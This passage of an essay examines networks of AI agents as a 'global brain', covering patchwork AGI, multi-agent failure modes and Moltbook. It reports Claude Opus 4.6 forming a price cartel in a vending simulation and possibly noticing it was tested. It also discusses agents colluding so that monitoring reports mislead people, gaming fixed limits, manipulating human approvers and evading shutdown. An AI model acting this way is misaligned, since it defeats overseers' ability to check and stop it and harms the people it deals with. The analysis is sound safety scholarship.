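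Individuals have little reason to avoid relying on the same model, because it does help them. Suppose 100 people work separately on a problem, and each has a 1 per cent chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. If they all instead ask the same model, which has a 30 per cent chance and gives everyone the same answer, each person is thirty times as likely to get a solution, but the chance that anyone does falls to 30 per cent. If they all tried first and consulted the model afterwards, the group's chance would rise to 74 per cent, though most of them would feel that they had wasted their time. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) observed something similar in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*. Writers who received story ideas from a model wrote stories that readers rated as more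 creative, but the stories resembled each other more than those of writers who worked alone.

Burton mentions research on crowds that supports the same remedy. Knowledge can spread through a network without making everyone think alike when people exchange information with their neighbours, but diversity falls when one central member influences them all. A popular chatbot occupies that central position for hundreds of millions of people. It is also one of the large and influential machines that Hibbard expected in a global brain.

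Farrell and colleagues suggest building societies of models with different perspectives that argue with each other. This could recover some of the variety missing from a single model's average answer, because the training text still contains minority views. But prompting one model to play ten characters may not give ten independent opinions, because the characters would share its blind spots. Developers would need to train the models on different material and for different communities, which costs more than copying the best model ten times.

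## Networks made mostly of AI agents

A society of models that argue with each other would resemble the second kind of mindplex Goertzel described in 2003, which AI systems form without people. Nobody could build one then, but by 2026 companies and hobbyists were running large numbers of AI agents. These systems pursue a task over many steps with little human input, using tools and often exchanging messages with other agents. Heylighen's network was supposed to have human values because people did much of its thinking, so a network in which agents do most of the thinking would need another source for those values.

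### The same forecast, less comfort

Heylighen's forecast has gained new supporters. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself until it is godlike. In their account, earlier jumps in intelligence came from new forms of social life, such as larger primate groups, language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy he helped to run, but the system was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next jump to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

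They also write that "humans remain in the loop" but give little reason to expect this to last. With a trillion agents, people would make up less than 1 per cent of the network. Their account of history is not very reassuring either, since the apes that acquired language did not bring the other apes along.

Their most interesting evidence comes from single models. They report that the reasoning text of models such as DeepSeek-R1 often reads like a conversation between people with different views who question and correct each other. Training that rewarded only correct answers produced more of this conversation, and accuracy improved when the researchers amplified it. They conclude that good reasoning is social even within one mind. But if one model can produce the whole debate, a standalone superintelligence could have many of the advantages of a society without including anyone else.

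Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) share the forecast in *Distributional AGI Safety* but are more worried about it. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of AGI. For example, four agents could together write a financial report that none of them could write alone. The first would send the second to find company filings, the third to extract the figures and the fourth to analyse them, then combine the results.

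One argument for expecting patchworks of specialist AI agents to form is that specialists are cheap. Suppose a general model charges $1 for any task, while a specialist charges 5 cents and can do nine tasks in ten. A program that can tell when the specialist has failed could try it first and use the general model only for the failures, at an average cost of 15 cents per task. But if the general model's price falls to 5 cents, trying the specialist first saves nothing. The economic case for a patchwork therefore depends on general models staying more expensive than specialists, although specialists might still have data or tools that the general model lacks.

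Tomašev and colleagues add that the agents may be copies of one model, which would make them easier to coordinate. This blurs the distinction between a network and a single AI system. A thousand copies of a model that divide up a job in one company's data centre form a network, but they share an owner, a training history and probably many faults, and the network includes no humans. People who fear a standalone superintelligence would have little reason to fear such a network less.

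People might still be part of a patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues expect people mainly to organize the agents and verify their work, but they also consider a network that sets its own objectives and hires people only for narrow expert tasks or physical jobs.

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Susan Schneider (2024) argues that very capable AI systems will link search engines, apps, sensors and users into one or more networks that adapt and may develop goals. A person becomes a "dynamical node" in such a network by sending it information and receiving feedback, as social media users already do. A beach camera that only sends pictures is a simpler kind of node. Schneider keeps the name "global brain" but calls Heylighen and Goertzel's older version of the idea utopian, because they did not anticipate misaligned AI, cyberattacks and social media bubbles.

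She is cautious about whether a global brain exists yet. She thinks the AI systems and human nodes are already here, but that it is hard to tell from outside how closely the services work together. She expects a global brain within five to ten years if current trends continue. It might be autonomous or "leashed in", meaning controlled by an organization. A leashed one could serve a surveillance state or a company that profits from manipulating its users, so even a global brain under human control might be bad for most of its nodes.

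All these writers accept some form of the emergence claim. Heylighen found it reassuring that such a network would have no one in charge. Schneider sees this as the danger, as do Tomašev and colleagues, because nobody would have designed the whole network or be responsible for it. Evans and colleagues are more hopeful, but only if people build the right institutions.

### When every part passes its test

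Schneider calls her main worry the "AI Megasystem Control Problem". Each company tests its own AI, but services from many companies interact, and no company or government has the authority to control them all. She compares testing one product to studying a single bird to explain a flock. A hundred services can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so nobody could test every combination even if the companies allowed it.

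She cites an OpenAI experiment in which teams of agents playing hide-and-seek learned to collect objects that gave them an advantage. This is weaker evidence than she suggests, because the agents found new ways to pursue a goal their designers had chosen. A megasystem would be most dangerous if it acquired new goals.

An experiment on language models comes closer to the problem she describes. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents at random and asked both to choose a name from a short list. The two gained points if they chose the same name and lost points otherwise. Each agent was given only its own last few rounds and was not told that it belonged to a group. Each group still settled on a single name. Groups also settled on some names much more often than others,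 even when individual agents showed no preference for those names.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose half the agents start by saying A and half by saying B. After a mismatch, an agent that said A switches 40 per cent of the time, and one that said B switches 60 per cent of the time. If *a* is the share of agents saying A, each round changes that share by

0.6*a*(1 − *a*) − 0.4*a*(1 − *a*) = 0.2*a*(1 − *a*).

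The share rises from 50 to 55 per cent in the first round and passes 95 per cent in the fourteenth. A test of each agent's first choice would have found no bias.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always gave the same alternative name. Once there were enough of them, the whole group adopted that name, though the number needed varied greatly between models. A small minority of agents could therefore change what a network does without persuading any person. In this experiment, however, the researchers set the goal of matching names, and the agents decided only which name to use.

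*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) identifies three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way, like two self-driving cars that each wait for the other to go first. In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other or people nearby. In collusion, agents cooperate when people wanted them to compete, as when rival sellers agree on a high price.

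This classification helps explain why making each agent obey its owner isn't enough. Two perfectly obedient agents may still fight if their owners want the same piece of land. A remedy for one kind of failure can also cause another. Letting agents talk freely would help the two cars, but it would also help the sellers collude. Kushal Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), where language models traded in a simulated market. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other, although some models were much more inclined to collude than others.

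A simulation by the company Andon Labs shows how easily collusion can begin. In *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), agents ran competing vending machines and could email each other. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to charge the same prices. Its instructions were to make as much money as possible, and it came up with the cartel itself. There were signs that the model had identified the setting as a simulation, so it might behave better, or at least more carefully, in a real business.

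Collusion matters especially for safety because many safety plans rely on one AI system to check another. If the two cooperate, their reports may reassure people without informing them. Hammond and colleagues also expect agents that act and adapt on their own to have an advantage over systems with people in the loop, which is the same point as the bottleneck objection.

### Rules for a market of agents

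Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage in a network of agents. Nobody can easily read the thoughts of a single powerful AI, but agents that trade and send messages leave records that an outsider can inspect, and whoever runs their marketplace can set its rules. The researchers propose keeping agents in a market with controlled access to the Internet, banks and power grids. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and automatic circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or stop trading when something looked wrong.

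Agents would also leave a deposit before taking on dangerous work and lose it if they were caught cheating. The deposit would have to be large if cheating were hard to detect. An agent that could gain $1,000 by cheating, with a 1 per cent chance of getting caught, would profit on average unless the deposit was at least $100,000. Even a large deposit would deter only agents, or owners, that cared about losing the money.

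People would have to approve actions with serious effects in the real world. If a million agents each asked for one approval a day, and each approval took a minute, about 2,100 people working eight-hour days could handle the requests. If each agent asked once a minute, it would take three million. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a capable network might overwhelm its human checkers or manipulate them. They also propose keeping some limits secret and changing them often, because agents could stay just below a fixed limit, as they might on a stock exchange.

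Careful agents would be slower and more expensive than careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful agents charge more, but this works only if customers can tell good certificates from bad ones. They also propose charges for harm to outsiders, but someone would first have to estimate that harm.

Evans and colleagues similarly want to rely on institutions more than on the virtue of each agent. A courtroom works, they argue, because judge, lawyer and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. They suggest that a government could use its own AI systems to audit those of companies, and its branches could use theirs to check each other. But courts also work because judges have reputations and consciences, and differ from the lawyers who appear before them. If copies of one model filled every role, they might all overlook the same mistake.

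The main difficulty is who would control the market. Tomašev and colleagues recognize that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI, might take over the systems that enforce its rules. Whoever did so would have central control of a supposedly decentralized network and could turn the rules against everyone else. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) sensibly recommends starting small, for example with agents that manage electricity on a university campus. Such trials could show whether the rules work for ordinary agents, but a much more capable network might find weaknesses the trials did not reveal.

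### Who was steering Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. People were only supposed to watch. Within days, agents there appeared to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a crab-themed religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it the very early stages of the singularity.

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent active on its owner's computer and wakes it at regular intervals. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used this schedule to estimate how many agents were acting on their own. He expected an agent on a timer to post at fairly even intervals and one that a person kept prompting to post less regularly. For each author with at least five posts, he divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their average. An agent that posts after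 4, 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a ratio of about 0.16. One that posts after 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours has the same average interval but a ratio of 1.5.

| Score | Li's interpretation | Share of 9,838 authors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Mostly autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

These figures probably exaggerate human influence. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports that Moltbook's instructions told agents to check the site every half hour and then perhaps write something. An agent with a one-in-eight chance of posting at each check would post every four hours on average without any human involvement, but its score would be the square root of 7/8, or about 0.94. If its posting rate also changes from day to day, the score can exceed 1, and Li would then count the agent as human-influenced.

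He tried to validate the method using a security breach that closed the site for 44 hours, after which owners had to renew their agents' access. Of the authors that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This suggests that their owners were paying attention, but it is not evidence that the owners wrote the posts. He also attributes a later rise in regular posting to automated agents that resumed before their owners did, which is hard to reconcile with his account of the first six hours.

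There is better evidence of human steering than timing. Li reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, or roughly 88 per account. Journalists found that people could post directly as any agent. Four accounts produced about a third of the comments in Li's main comment data, nearly all on one day.

The number of agents was misleading. Moltbook's homepage later advertised more than 2.8 million, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), but Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 120,811 had posted anything by 9 March. *MoltGraph* (2026) links 2,328 agents, which the founder had created for maintenance and testing, to his X account, and no more than four to any other account.

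Li also traced six themes that had alarmed or amused the public, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. He attributes four to people, including the religion and the manifestos. Posts against humanity fell from 0.43 per cent of the total before the shutdown to 0.06 per cent afterwards. A fifth theme, agents' fondness for the phrase "my human", came from the site's instructions, and the origin of the sixth, the supposed secret languages, is unclear. These attributions rely partly on his timing method, but people may well have influenced the most frightening posts on Moltbook more than they influenced most others.

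Many of Moltbook's aims therefore came from people, though hardly in the way Heylighen had hoped. Much of the influence came from people who wanted attention or had something to sell. After the restart, promotional posts returned fastest, presumably because the owners of the agents posting them had the strongest reason to reconnect.

### A crowd without a memory

Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments and found little that resembled a conversation. More than nine in ten authors never returned to a discussion they had started. When one agent replied to another, the other replied back in only 3.3 per cent of cases, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. About two thirds of comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them.

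Heylighen expected a network to learn by strengthening useful links. Upvotes could have done this on Moltbook by marking good answers, but 97.3 per cent of comments received none, so the network had almost no way to separate useful comments from useless ones.

Researchers disagree about whether the agents developed shared norms. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that the average topic of discussion settled quickly, but that individual agents hardly changed in response to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. No lasting leaders emerged, and the agents had no shared memory of who had been influential. *MoltNet* (2026), however, followed 148,000 agents for a month and concluded that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities.

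Both findings may be partly right, because an agent can follow a norm without having acquired it. A language model that reads ten posts in a certain style will tend to write an eleventh in the same style, and may drop that style when it next reads something else. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) also points out that agents may seem to influence each other when they are only responding to the same events. To show that an agent had acquired a norm, researchers would need to move it to another community and see whether it kept its old habits.

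The instructions had a much clearer effect. Agents regularly downloaded a checklist from Moltbook and worked through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared six changes to the site's instructions with what the agents did next. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. A redesign of the checklist on 1 March halved daily posts. The operator could therefore easily control a network of tens of thousands of agents by changing one file, and an intruder who changed it might have had the same power.

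None of this supports the emergence claim much. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites a study in which Moltbook agents succeeded at only 6.7 per cent of cooperative tasks, and reasonably describes this as detectable coordination but not a reliable ability to cooperate. Still, a social network is a poor test of what agents can do together. The agents had no common task, and their owners gained little if a discussion went well. A patchwork that wrote financial reports would have a task and a customer to judge the result.

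### Agents that people could still switch off

Agents with a task can coordinate more closely. In the naming experiment, they settled on a shared choice that nobody had made for them, and in the vending-machine simulation, they fixed prices without being told to.

Goertzel imagined that a mindplex of AI systems would have an awareness of its own. Agents evidently don't need such awareness to carry out a joint plan that no person chose. They don't need a permanent organization either, since a temporary group can do harm before it dissolves. Such plans are a problem for the value claim, even though the price-fixing served a goal that people had set. People built the agents, trained them on human writing and gave them their task, but that was not enough to determine what the agents would do together.

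This evidence does not show that a network of agents can do without people. Moltbook's agents needed people to pay for their computers and renew their access. Of the 629 apparently autonomous authors Li first identified, 474 posted nothing more once he extended the study, probably because their owners had lost interest. The vending-machine agents acted only in a simulation that its makers could stop. Unlike Heylighen's Global Brain, these networks depended on people mainly as owners and operators, and hardly at all for their thinking.

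This dependence gives people more control than they would have as thinking parts of the network, as long as somebody notices a problem in time and has the authority to act. A company can switch off agents in its own data centre. But closing Moltbook would only have removed a meeting place, because the agents ran on their owners' computers and could have met elsewhere. Thousands of owners would have had to act to stop them all, and many had forgotten about their agents.

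It would be harder still if agents could earn money and rent their own computers. An agent that paid its own bills would keep running after its owner lost interest, and might have no owner whom a court could order to stop it. Tomašev and colleagues' rule that every agent, including those created by other agents, must have a legal owner would help prevent this, but only if the companies that rent out computers refused to serve agents without one.
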